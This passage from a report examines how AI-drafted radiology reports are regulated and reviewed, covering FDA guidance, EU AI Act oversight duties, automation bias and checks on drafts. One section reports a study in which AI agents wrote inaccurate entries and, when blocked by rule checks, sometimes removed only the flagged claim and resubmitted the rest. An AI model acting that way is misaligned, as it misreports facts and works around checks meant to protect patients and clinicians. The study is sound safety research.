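| 4. Independent review | Depends on what the developer discloses | Cannot rescue the tool, which already fails criterion 1 |

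The FDA still holds that software fails criterion 3 if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, the agency "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", which means it does not plan to apply the device rules. The summarising tool is therefore closer to a device the FDA chooses not to regulate than to software that falls outside the device definition. The FDA could change that policy by revising its guidance, without a new law.

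The condition that only one option be appropriate may also exclude many impressions. A new patch in the lung could be pneumonia, bleeding or cancer, so a tool that named only pneumonia might not qualify. A tool that listed all three might meet criterion 3 without enforcement discretion.

The FDA would still regulate the same summarising tool if the tool based a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources, such as published guidelines. A general-purpose language model that recommends a scan because similar reports in its training data did so would have trouble showing that its recommendation was based on such sources.

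Drawing the line at image analysis makes some sense, because a radiologist has already read the images when the summarising tool is used, whereas the image-reading tool may write its draft before anyone has read the scan. But the summarising tool can also be dangerous. It can leave out a tumour that the radiologist dictated, and the FDA doesn't have to test the tool before it goes on sale.

### What changed from the 2022 version

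Cooley describes the treatment of single recommendations as a significant change. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School, says that the FDA would previously have regulated the tool that summarises a radiologist's findings, and that the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases". He also warns that such a tool could produce a wrong recommendation that the clinician doesn't catch.

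The FDA also relaxed its position on some risk scores. For example, it now tolerates software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from test results and smoking history, but not software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to criterion 4. In a first revision on 6 January, it discussed time pressure under both criteria 3 and 4. On 29 January it deleted two references to time-critical decisions, so time pressure now falls mainly under criterion 4, although several of the FDA's examples still cite both criteria.

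The revision did not change the rule on images. Lotter expected little effect on traditional radiology AI, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) reads the revision as confirming that software needs FDA oversight if it analyses images to make diagnostic recommendations. The ACR says this generally includes online services that interpret scans directly for consumers.

### What criterion 4 does not test

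Criterion 4 is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgment. In practice it requires a kind of traceability, since the clinician must be able to identify the inputs, the guideline and how the software applied the guideline to the inputs. Clinicians who can trace a recommendation may still miss its errors, and the FDA sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The closest it comes is saying that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Developers could plant errors in such a test, but the FDA doesn't ask for this.

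Suppose the radiologist missed a second nodule in the left lung. The summarising tool displays every dictated finding, cites the right guideline and correctly shows how the guideline applies to a solid 7 mm nodule. The radiologist can review the recommendation's entire basis and find no error. The FDA wants a tool's inputs to include all material information, but neither the software nor anyone who checks only the dictated text can detect that a nodule is missing.

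The FDA also suggests showing how the software's logic applied to the patient. If the software follows fixed rules, the developer can show the steps that led to the output. A language model's citations and rationales may not reflect how it produced the output, even when they look complete.

The criterion also depends on what the developer intends and provides, not on how radiologists use the tool in practice. The statement that a professional should review, revise and finalise the summary describes the tool's intended use. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, so it doesn't require a hospital to allow time for the review or a radiologist to look at the scan again.

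### Breakthrough designations

Several companies have announced that the FDA gave their software that reads images and drafts reports "breakthrough device designation", which is not clearance. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* is voluntary and offers companies more contact with the agency and priority review. To qualify, a device must provide for more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meet at least one of four other criteria. A company can apply for the designation at any time before it asks for permission to sell the device, and should hear the decision within 60 days.

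After designation, the company can hold short, focused discussions with FDA staff, go over its plan for collecting data with them and seek agreement on a clinical study protocol. It still has to meet the FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness before it can sell the product.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the large practice Radiology Partners, announced an FDA breakthrough designation for Cognita CXR, which drafts findings from chest X-rays. The company calls it the first such designation for a generative AI model in radiology. The designation dates from March 2026, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026).

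In June, Aidoc announced a breakthrough designation for First Read. The designation covers only four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays (Aidoc, 2026), but Aidoc wants the product to draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). The designation is therefore not an endorsement of the whole draft, since it leaves out nearly all of those findings.

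In November, Harrison.ai announced an FDA breakthrough device designation for software that drafts reports from the current scan, earlier scans and reports, and the patient's history. The company notes in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, which matches the FDA's totals of 210 authorisations and 1,320 designations by 30 June 2026. The remaining devices have not necessarily failed, because many designations are recent and their holders may not have applied yet. The FDA's count of authorisations also excludes designated devices that it authorised for a different use.

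### Has the FDA authorised any of these products?

Palmer reported in June 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any tool that drafts reports from images, and that companies could not sell these tools without authorisation. Practices were using them only in research studies approved by an ethics board. There is no sign of an authorisation since then. Harrison.ai described its drafting software as investigational in its November announcement, and Imaging Technology News still described First Read that way in a report dated 30 November. The FDA generally doesn't disclose designations or applications before it authorises a device, so other products may be under review.

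Some announcements about related products are easy to mistake for authorisation of drafting software. The FDA's list of authorised breakthrough devices includes Aidoc's software for triaging body CT scans and Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise, but neither is its maker's drafting product. In September the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the tool as software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities, not software that writes reports.

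Investigational use can still reach ordinary patients. According to Palmer, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units, where one of its radiologists expected it to have the most immediate impact. Doctors there often make urgent decisions, and the FDA expects automation bias to be worst when decisions are urgent.

### What evidence the FDA asks for

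The evidence a company must provide depends on the device's route to market. In a 510(k) application, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) notes that this route typically requires no clinical trials proving safety and effectiveness, and that a notable number of breakthrough devices use it. Submission numbers on the FDA's list show that 15 of the 25 breakthrough devices authorised in the first half of 2026 used this route. A drafting product with breakthrough status may therefore not have been tested in a randomised trial with radiologists. About one in ten authorised breakthrough devices has since been recalled.

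The FDA does not seem to have published a standard specifically for AI-drafted reports, and Palmer describes the agency as still defining its approach. Developers normally test radiology software one finding at a time, which is hard to do when a draft can mention thousands. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible". A draft can also misstate a finding's location, severity or change since the last scan.

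False findings also add up across a report. Suppose software checks for 100 findings and has a specificity of 99% for each, which would be excellent for a single-finding detector. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false finding in a patient with none of the 100 conditions would be:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Lowering this to about 5% would require 99.95% specificity for each finding. Real errors are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but a test of a few important findings could miss most of the false statements a radiologist would have to delete.

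The FDA is funding work on how to test whole reports. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, describes a September contract to develop a method in which several language models judge AI-generated reports, across one million examinations. Cognita has an interest in the result because it wants authorisation for its own drafting product. Radiologists would also need to check the models' judgments, as they did with RadMatch. Even if the method graded drafts accurately, it would not measure how many of their errors radiologists correct before signing.

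## What do European law, the WHO and radiology societies ask of human review?

European law will require companies to build drafting software so that people can oversee it, and hospitals to assign that oversight to competent staff. It does not require a radiologist to read and sign every report. Where that duty exists, it comes from national rules on who may issue a report and from professional standards.

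### Which drafting software counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the Act's current wording, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device must pass an outside assessment before sale.

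The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 determines which devices need that assessment. Software that provides information for diagnosis falls into class IIa or higher, so its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. Software that drafts findings from a scan is therefore almost certainly high-risk.

A radiologist's review doesn't change this. The Act exempts some systems that only improve the result of work a person has already finished, but the exemption is limited to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement. The United States likewise treats image-reading software as a device, however carefully someone checks its output.

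Tools that work only from dictated text are harder to classify. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the four US criteria, so whether such a tool is a device depends on whether its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A tool that writes an impression with a likely diagnosis probably qualifies, but one that only moves dictated sentences into a template may not. If it isn't a device, it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act either, because Annex III of that Act does not list report writing.

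Companies that sell drafting as one part of a larger product may also cite a 2026 amendment. Under it, components used solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health. This exclusion seems not to cover drafting, because a draft that omits a tumour could endanger the patient's health.

The Act also applies outside Europe if people use an AI system's output in the EU. It would cover a company in India that used drafting software to report scans for a Belgian hospital.

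### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for medical devices on 2 August 2027, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Many summaries give an earlier date, 2 December 2027, which applies to Annex III systems.

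Some products will be exempt from the duties even after August 2028. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. The exemption covers both the company and the hospitals that use the product. It will probably matter less for drafting software than for scanners, because its developers tend to update it often. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to many public hospitals.

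Organisations must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the amendments they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. This is a weak safeguard for report review, because even physicians with 20 hours of AI training reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors.

The other duty is to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin, products already on sale have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty seems to cover drafts written from a scan. The Act exempts software that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input, so some dictation tools may be exempt. Like HL7's AI label, the mark doesn't show whether anyone has checked the text.

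### How the Act fits with the Medical Device Regulation

A drafting product must already meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation and measures to reduce errors in use. The AI Act will add duties on logging, transparency and human oversight. Manufacturers can keep the documents for both laws in one file, and Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects a single integrated assessment. The European Commission published questions and answers on how the two laws overlap, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), before the dates changed.

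In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Parliament and the member states rejected this in their May 2026 deal on the amendments, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the Commission's separate proposal to revise the device rules is still under negotiation. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), notes that several governments still support limiting how the Act applies to medical devices. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, so the oversight rules could change again before they apply.

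Such a change might not alter much in substance. Team-NB points out that the same requirements would otherwise have moved into the device regulations.

The Act now also contains a narrower way to reduce its requirements, for products whose own legislation gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify by August 2027 which requirements it will limit for these products. It may limit those on logging, transparency and human oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26, so the manufacturer's obligations could shrink while the hospital's stayed the same.

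### What Article 14 requires of the software

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Companies can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
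- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

If a draft describes a "stable 7 mm nodule", the software might have to warn the radiologist about scans on which it performs poorly and let them change or delete any sentence. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* gives overriding output as an example of what an interface should let users do. Even with these features, a radiologist could still sign the draft after a five-second glance.

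Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only awareness of automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes the article as going further and requiring that people be able to recognise and counteract the bias. The paper also cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable, so awareness alone may do little to counteract the bias.

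The Act has a much stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the logs must identify those people. The Act has no similar rule requiring even one radiologist to confirm what software finds in a medical image. European lawmakers may have seen less need for one because doctors already sign radiology reports.

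### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify their profession. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the scan, but the Act does not limit how many drafts a person may review per hour, and it leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources.

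Hospitals must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, which may prove to be the more important duty. If the instructions require a radiologist to examine the images and correct every draft, a hospital that released unread drafts would break European law. The duty to review each report would then come from the product's intended use, so it might not apply to a product approved for use without review.

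The hospital must also monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. Fines for companies and hospitals can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies.

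Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers before introducing a high-risk system, but it doesn't require a hospital to tell a patient that software drafted their report. This is because its duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions covers only Annex III systems.

### Logs and explanations as aids to oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, for "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. The logs are meant to help identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let the hospital supervise the software. This traceability covers how the system operates, not the source of each statement in a report. A log could record which version of a model processed a chest CT and when, without linking the word "stable" in the report to either of the two scans being compared.

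Companies and hospitals must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have them if a nodule in a signed report turned out to be cancer a year later. Six months is hard to defend as a suitable period for software that compares scans taken a year apart.

Article 13 treats explanation mainly as a way to help people interpret an AI system's output. The system's instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not require a heatmap or a written rationale for each finding.

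Companies need other evidence to show that a system is safe. Article 9 requires them to test it against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. Under Article 15, the system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state its level of accuracy. Complete logs or explanations of the software's findings wouldn't be enough to meet these requirements. Logs can still provide indirect evidence, for instance by showing that a software update coincided with a rise in corrections.

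Elnaeem describes FUTURE-AI, a voluntary guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries that goes further on record-keeping. It makes traceability one of its six principles and recommends logging both the AI's predictions and the clinicians' decisions. A hospital that logs both could see which AI suggestions its radiologists accepted, but not which of those were wrong.

### The WHO's guidance

The World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models in 2024. These models, like image-based drafting software, can take in several types of data, such as images and text. Elnaeem reports that the guidance contains more than 40 recommendations, warns that the models can produce false or incomplete statements, and stresses human verification. It also warns that they can encourage automation bias among health professionals.

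The guidance has no legal force. It gives governments the main responsibility for regulation and urges them to require audits of widely deployed models after release. These audits might not cover radiologists' corrections. The WHO's earlier 2021 guidance lists transparency and explainability among its ethical principles, alongside safety and accountability. It treats explainability as a separate aim, so an explainable system still has to be shown to be safe.

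### The radiology societies

The newest text from a radiology society is the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The ACR's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the ACR's *First practice parameter for imaging AI*. It is meant for everyone who deploys or uses imaging AI, including physicians, data scientists and administrators. AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* lists its topics as choosing tools, evaluating them before use, monitoring their performance and protecting patients' privacy.

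Following the parameter can earn a facility a designation from the College, but is not legally required. The standard preamble to the College's practice parameters states that they are not inflexible rules and should not establish a legal standard of care. A formal accreditation programme for imaging AI would probably carry more weight. AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI* reports that the College is still developing one.

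The College also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor their AI tools. If a registry used the signed report as the correct answer, drafting software would appear more accurate the more often radiologists accepted wrong drafts. AuntMinnie reports that the College is working on better reference standards for AI output.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has issued separate position statements on autonomous and generative AI. It asks its members to supervise such tools closely and calls for continuous monitoring, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

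In January 2024 both colleges joined the European Society of Radiology, the Canadian Association of Radiologists and the Radiological Society of North America in a statement on developing, buying and monitoring AI tools. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the statement suggests ways to check that tools remain stable and safe in use, and to assess whether they are suitable to work autonomously. The European society therefore signed a statement that proposes assessing tools for autonomous use rather than ruling it out.

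### Who has to sign the report

The texts on AI mostly concern the oversight of systems. The requirement to sign each report is older and has little to do with AI. For example, the American College of Radiology's parameter on communicating imaging findings already covers proofreading and signatures.

The person who signs the report isn't always a radiologist. Elnaeem explains that an interpreting physician signs the definitive report in the United States and many other countries. In the UK, suitably trained sonographers, who carry out ultrasound examinations, can issue reports on their own authority within a defined scope. Other countries do not recognise reporting by sonographers. Elnaeem found no framework that transfers any responsibility for the report to software.

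A signature requirement establishes who is responsible but does not describe how to check a draft. Elnaeem recommends comparing AI-written text with the images and measurements line by line, checking sides and units, and confirming every comparison against the actual earlier report. Departments should also record which AI tool contributed and where the reader disagreed with it. These rules are sensible, but they come from one researcher's review of ultrasound practice. Elnaeem found no experiment that had exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so nobody knows how well the rules work there.

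### The texts compared

| Text and force | Who reviews | What they review | Traceability | Measuring the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding, for medical devices from August 2028 | Competent people assigned by the hospital | The system and its output, with no general rule for each report | Logs of how the system functioned | Oversight must be effective, but the Act sets no target |
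| WHO guidance, 2021 and 2024: advice, mainly to governments | Health professionals who use the model | The model's output | Transparency is an ethical principle | Audits of widely used models |
| ACR–SIIM parameter, 2026: voluntary | Staff of the imaging facility | AI tools, before and during use | Not among its main topics | Monitoring of the tools |
| ACR parameter on communication, 2025: voluntary | The physician who issues the report | Each final report | Archiving of preliminary reports | No measure of errors caught |
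| Joint statement of five societies, 2024: advice | Practices that use AI | The tools' stability and safety | Not among its main topics | Monitoring of the tools |
| Elnaeem, 2026: one researcher's recommendations | Whoever prepares or signs the report | Every line of AI-written text | A record of the tool, its version and disagreements | Audits of accepted and overridden advice |

The AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to measure how well human review works. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that a system meets the Act's other requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a company should plant errors in draft reports and count how many of those errors radiologists catch. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, but the Commission has to issue guidelines on these requirements and could clarify the point there.

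Without such a test, two hospitals could look equally compliant even if one signed off far more wrong reports. Suppose both use the same software, 10% of its drafts contain a significant error, and radiologists introduce an error into 1% of the sound ones. Radiologists miss the errors in 10% of the flawed drafts at one hospital and 60% at the other. They would then sign about 19 wrong reports per 1,000 at the first hospital and about 69 at the second. Both hospitals could have qualified staff, complete logs and a signature on every report. Article 26 would require both to monitor the software, but not to count the errors their radiologists missed, unless the manufacturer's instructions required it.

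## How can review be organised so that it finds errors?

Suppose a hospital finds that its radiologists sign 60% of flawed drafts without correcting the error. It could change the order in which they see the scan and the draft, what they have to confirm on screen, or how much time they have for each report. Reordering is the most obvious change, and it has brought only a modest benefit in experiments.

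### Reading the scan before the draft

In an unaided first look, the reporting software hides the draft until the radiologist has examined the scan. The radiologist then has their own judgment to compare with the draft. This should weaken anchoring and make findings missing from the draft easier to notice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then revealed the flags and could revise their answers.

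When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing it. For findings on which experts usually agree, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small for a study of 19 people, and the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy (91% and 90%).

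The benefit also came mostly from rejecting false findings. When the AI was wrong, radiologists missed 27% of real findings if they saw the flags immediately and 25% if they answered first, with no detectable difference between the two. This experiment doesn't show that an unaided first look prevents omissions, though it still seems the most natural defence against them.

Evidence from human patients is mixed on whether radiologists should read a scan before seeing the AI's output. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of lung nodule detection on CT, found two studies that compared showing the AI's marks after a first reading with showing them from the start. Showing them afterwards raised sensitivity by about two percentage points, but reading took longer. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice nearly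 as often when they saw it after making a first decision as when they saw it before.

Recording the first impression lets the hospital compare it with the draft, but may also make radiologists stubborn. Fogliato's radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, although the AI alone was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A reporting system could counter this by listing each conflict between the recorded impression and the draft, and prompting the radiologist to reopen the image and resolve it.

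Answering first took no extra time in the experiment, but both groups filled in the same 33-item form, whereas a radiologist who edits a draft normally fills in no form. Drafts saved about 29 seconds per X-ray at Northwestern, so a record that took half a minute to write would cancel the saving. A few words, such as "nodule right upper lobe, nothing else", would be enough for the comparison.

### Confirming details and marking the software's text

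People easily miss a wrong side, a missing negation, a wrong unit or a wrong comparison date because each changes only a word or a number. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had 12 radiologists proofread reports with planted errors. In one group of six, the two residents found 7 and 5 of the 18 errors of side, while the two senior radiologists found 15 and 14. The same residents found only 1 and 2 of 12 errors in details such as dates and units. Two residents in the other group found errors of side as well as the first group's senior radiologists did, so individual performance varies a good deal.

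With separate confirmation, the radiologist answers questions about details such as which side a nodule is on, its diameter, the presence of fluid and the date of the earlier scan, and the software compares each answer with the draft. The draft's answers are hidden so that the radiologist has to check each detail, whereas they could tick a box marked "left" without looking at the image. The proofreading results show why this step might be needed, but not whether it works. Each question takes a few seconds, so a department would probably keep them for abnormal findings and for whatever the referring doctor asked.

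Marking which sentences came from software adds almost no work for the radiologist. The marks are most useful in a mixed report, where they separate sentences the radiologist dictated from those that nobody has yet compared with the scan. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want reporting systems to show where content came from so that radiologists can review reports this way. The marks add little if software wrote the whole draft, and in any report they can never reveal a missing finding.

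*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* offers some indirect support for marking AI-drafted text as such. When the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that reading came from AI rather than from a person. For example, if they corrected half of the wrong human readings, they would correct about two-thirds of the wrong AI readings. Scepticism towards software could explain this, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

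### Searching for what the draft leaves out

The radiologist looks for omissions by going through the scan region by region, regardless of what the draft mentions. For a chest CT, these regions might include the tops of the lungs, the airways, the lymph nodes, the bones and the visible part of the liver.

A list can also narrow the search. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khoobi and colleagues, readers made an average of 205 quick eye movements across the X-ray when they wrote the report in their own words, 123 with an empty template and 97 with an AI-filled one. The empty template hardly improved their accuracy, even though it reminded them of every finding they had to report. A list of places to look may work better than a list of findings, because it doesn't tell the radiologist what to expect there.

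Every item in that "empty" template was prefilled with "none" or "normal", so an item the reader had never considered looked the same as one they had checked and found normal. In a checklist meant to catch omissions, each item should stay blank until the radiologist answers it.

One extra minute of searching per report adds an hour and 40 minutes to a shift of 100 reports. Northwestern's saving of 29 seconds per X-ray would offset only about 49 minutes of that.

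### Protected time and training

Protected reading time means that a department doesn't use the time saved by AI drafting to have radiologists read more scans. The closest evidence is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which AI estimates pulled the experts' answers more strongly under time pressure. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct answers more often, so extra time may do more to keep measurements accurate than to stop radiologists from accepting a false finding. The extra time also helps only if radiologists spend it looking at the scan.

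A hospital can train its radiologists on the known errors of its own software. If the drafts tend to include false pneumothoraces and omit small nodules, radiologists can practise on archived scans whose drafts contain those errors, then see which ones they missed. Acosta and colleagues planted errors in their pilot so that they could control the number in each draft. A hospital could also vary the type of error to find out whether its radiologists miss omissions more often than false findings.

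General training about AI seems to be weaker protection. Physicians with 20 hours of it still reasoned less accurately when the AI's advice contained planted errors. Fogliato's participants all passed a ten-question test on the task and the AI's output before they began, yet the AI's flags still swayed those who saw them from the start. Training on specific failures may protect better, but the hospital would have to repeat it after each major software update, because a new version can fail in new ways.

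### Software that proofreads reports

A language model can read a report and flag contradictions, such as a nodule described as on the right in the findings but on the left in the impression. In February 2026, RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* described a test by Yifan Peng's team at Weill Cornell Medicine. The team trained an open model, Llama-3-70B, on chest X-ray reports with errors in negation, side, change since an earlier scan, and transcription. Training raised the model's score from 0.538 to 0.780, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors found with the share of alerts that were right.

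The team then had this model and GPT-4 check 55,339 real reports, and both flagged the same type of error in 606 of them. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one did in another 64. This disagreement suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error.

Shen and colleagues tested another model, DeepSeek-R1, on emergency reports. With six example reports in its instructions, it found 95% of the 60 errors in a test set from two other hospitals. It flagged 207 of 800 real reports, and senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of those (56.5%).

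Half the reports in the test sets contained errors, which makes any alert more likely to be right. False alarms were also more common in real use. The model wrongly flagged 90 of the 800 real reports, or about 11 per 100, compared with 5 of 100 in a planted-error test. The paper puts the real error rate at 14.6%, based on the 117 confirmed errors, but that is a minimum because it leaves out any errors the software missed. For the same reason, the 95% doesn't show what share of errors the software would find in practice.

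False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* describes a simple checker that flagged 192 of 1,000 reports, but only about 12 of the flagged reports contained an error. Adding one step to extract the relevant text and another to verify each alert reduced the number of flagged reports to 88, about 14 of which contained errors.

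The most favourable results come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports and found at least one error in 4.6% of them. The model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors. It took about six seconds per report, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent.

| Study | Real reports checked | Reports flagged | Alerts that were right |
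|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RSNA | 55,339 | 606 | 49.5% or 81.5% of a sample, depending on who had to agree |
| Shen and colleagues | 800 | 207 | 56.5% |
| *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, simple checker | 1,000 | 192 | 6.3% |
| Same study, with extraction and verification | 1,000 | 88 | 15.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 95,582 | About 4,900 | 90% |

These rates vary so widely that a hospital can't assume that any of them applies to it. Results also depend on the model and its instructions. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models without example reports and found that they failed at the task. The studies in the table also checked reports written by people, whereas AI drafts may contain fewer typing errors and more fluent but false statements, which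 are harder to detect from the text.

### Why a text checker cannot find a missed tumour

Two patients can have identical reports that describe the lungs as clear, even though one of them has a tumour that both the draft and the radiologist missed. A checker that receives only the text can't flag one report without flagging the other. A better language model would not help, because the information that distinguishes the two patients is in the scans.

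The studies' use of the word "omission" can hide this limit. Shen's model found all 12 planted omissions in one test, but these were mostly findings described in one part of the report and left out of the impression. Wang and colleagues define the term similarly and acknowledge that their checker can't tell whether the radiologist overlooked something on the scan.

Comparing the draft with other documents can reveal some omissions. If last year's report described a nodule and this year's doesn't mention it, a checker with access to both can flag the omission. Earlier reports won't mention a new tumour. Software that reads the scan could find it, but software trained on the same images as the drafting model may miss the same tumour.

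### Fixed rules and language-model checks compared

Software can also check statements before they enter the record. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared two such checks, fixed rules and a language model. They tested AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agents received patients' documents but no images. They then wrote a note on who had been told about a finding, wrote the radiology part of a draft for a cancer meeting, or reported the status of a recommended follow-up.

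Three radiologists prepared 48 fictional cases. Forty-three also had a version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that placed a pneumothorax on the wrong side. Six models attempted all 91 versions at each of three levels of protection, making 1,638 attempts in total. The lowest level had only standard system checks, such as access permissions. The next added 11 rules that checked, for instance, whether a cited source existed and was current. The highest level also used a language model to compare each entry with the available documents.

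| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard checks | 19.4% | – | – |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| With rules and language-model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

The improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance. The rules and the checker together lowered the rate by about a third, or 6.2 percentage points (plausible range 3.0 to 9.5).

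In one case, a CT scan unexpectedly showed a pulmonary embolism, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctor. An agent's note on the CT listed fluid around the lung, a finding from the previous day's X-ray, as already "communicated in person". A reader could easily have thought that the doctor knew about the CT. A rule blocked the entry because the report it cited belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the embolism in person.

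A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts that had at least one justified block, in some cases because the agent deleted only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. In a smaller test, a more powerful checker did not reduce errors further.

The cases with a misleading document also show the limits of traceability. Agents opened that document equally often whether or not they later made a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements in these cases cited it.

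The cases were fictional and text-only, so the error rates don't carry over to drafts written from scans. Even so, the results suggest letting the drafting software deal with most blocks before the radiologist sees the draft. About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but the agents completed their tasks about as often as before because they could revise an entry and try again. A radiologist who received that many false alerts would lose time and probably start to ignore them.

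### Monitoring the drafts and the review

Before using drafting software clinically, a hospital can run it on current scans and store the drafts without showing them to anyone. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent deployment. It shows how the software performs on the hospital's own patients, but not whether radiologists will catch its errors.

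During the silent period, the signed reports are also independent of the drafts, but they no longer are once radiologists start editing drafts. This matters for practices that measure accuracy against signed reports. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes one such practice, which uses language models to extract findings from reports to calculate an AI tool's sensitivity and positive predictive value.

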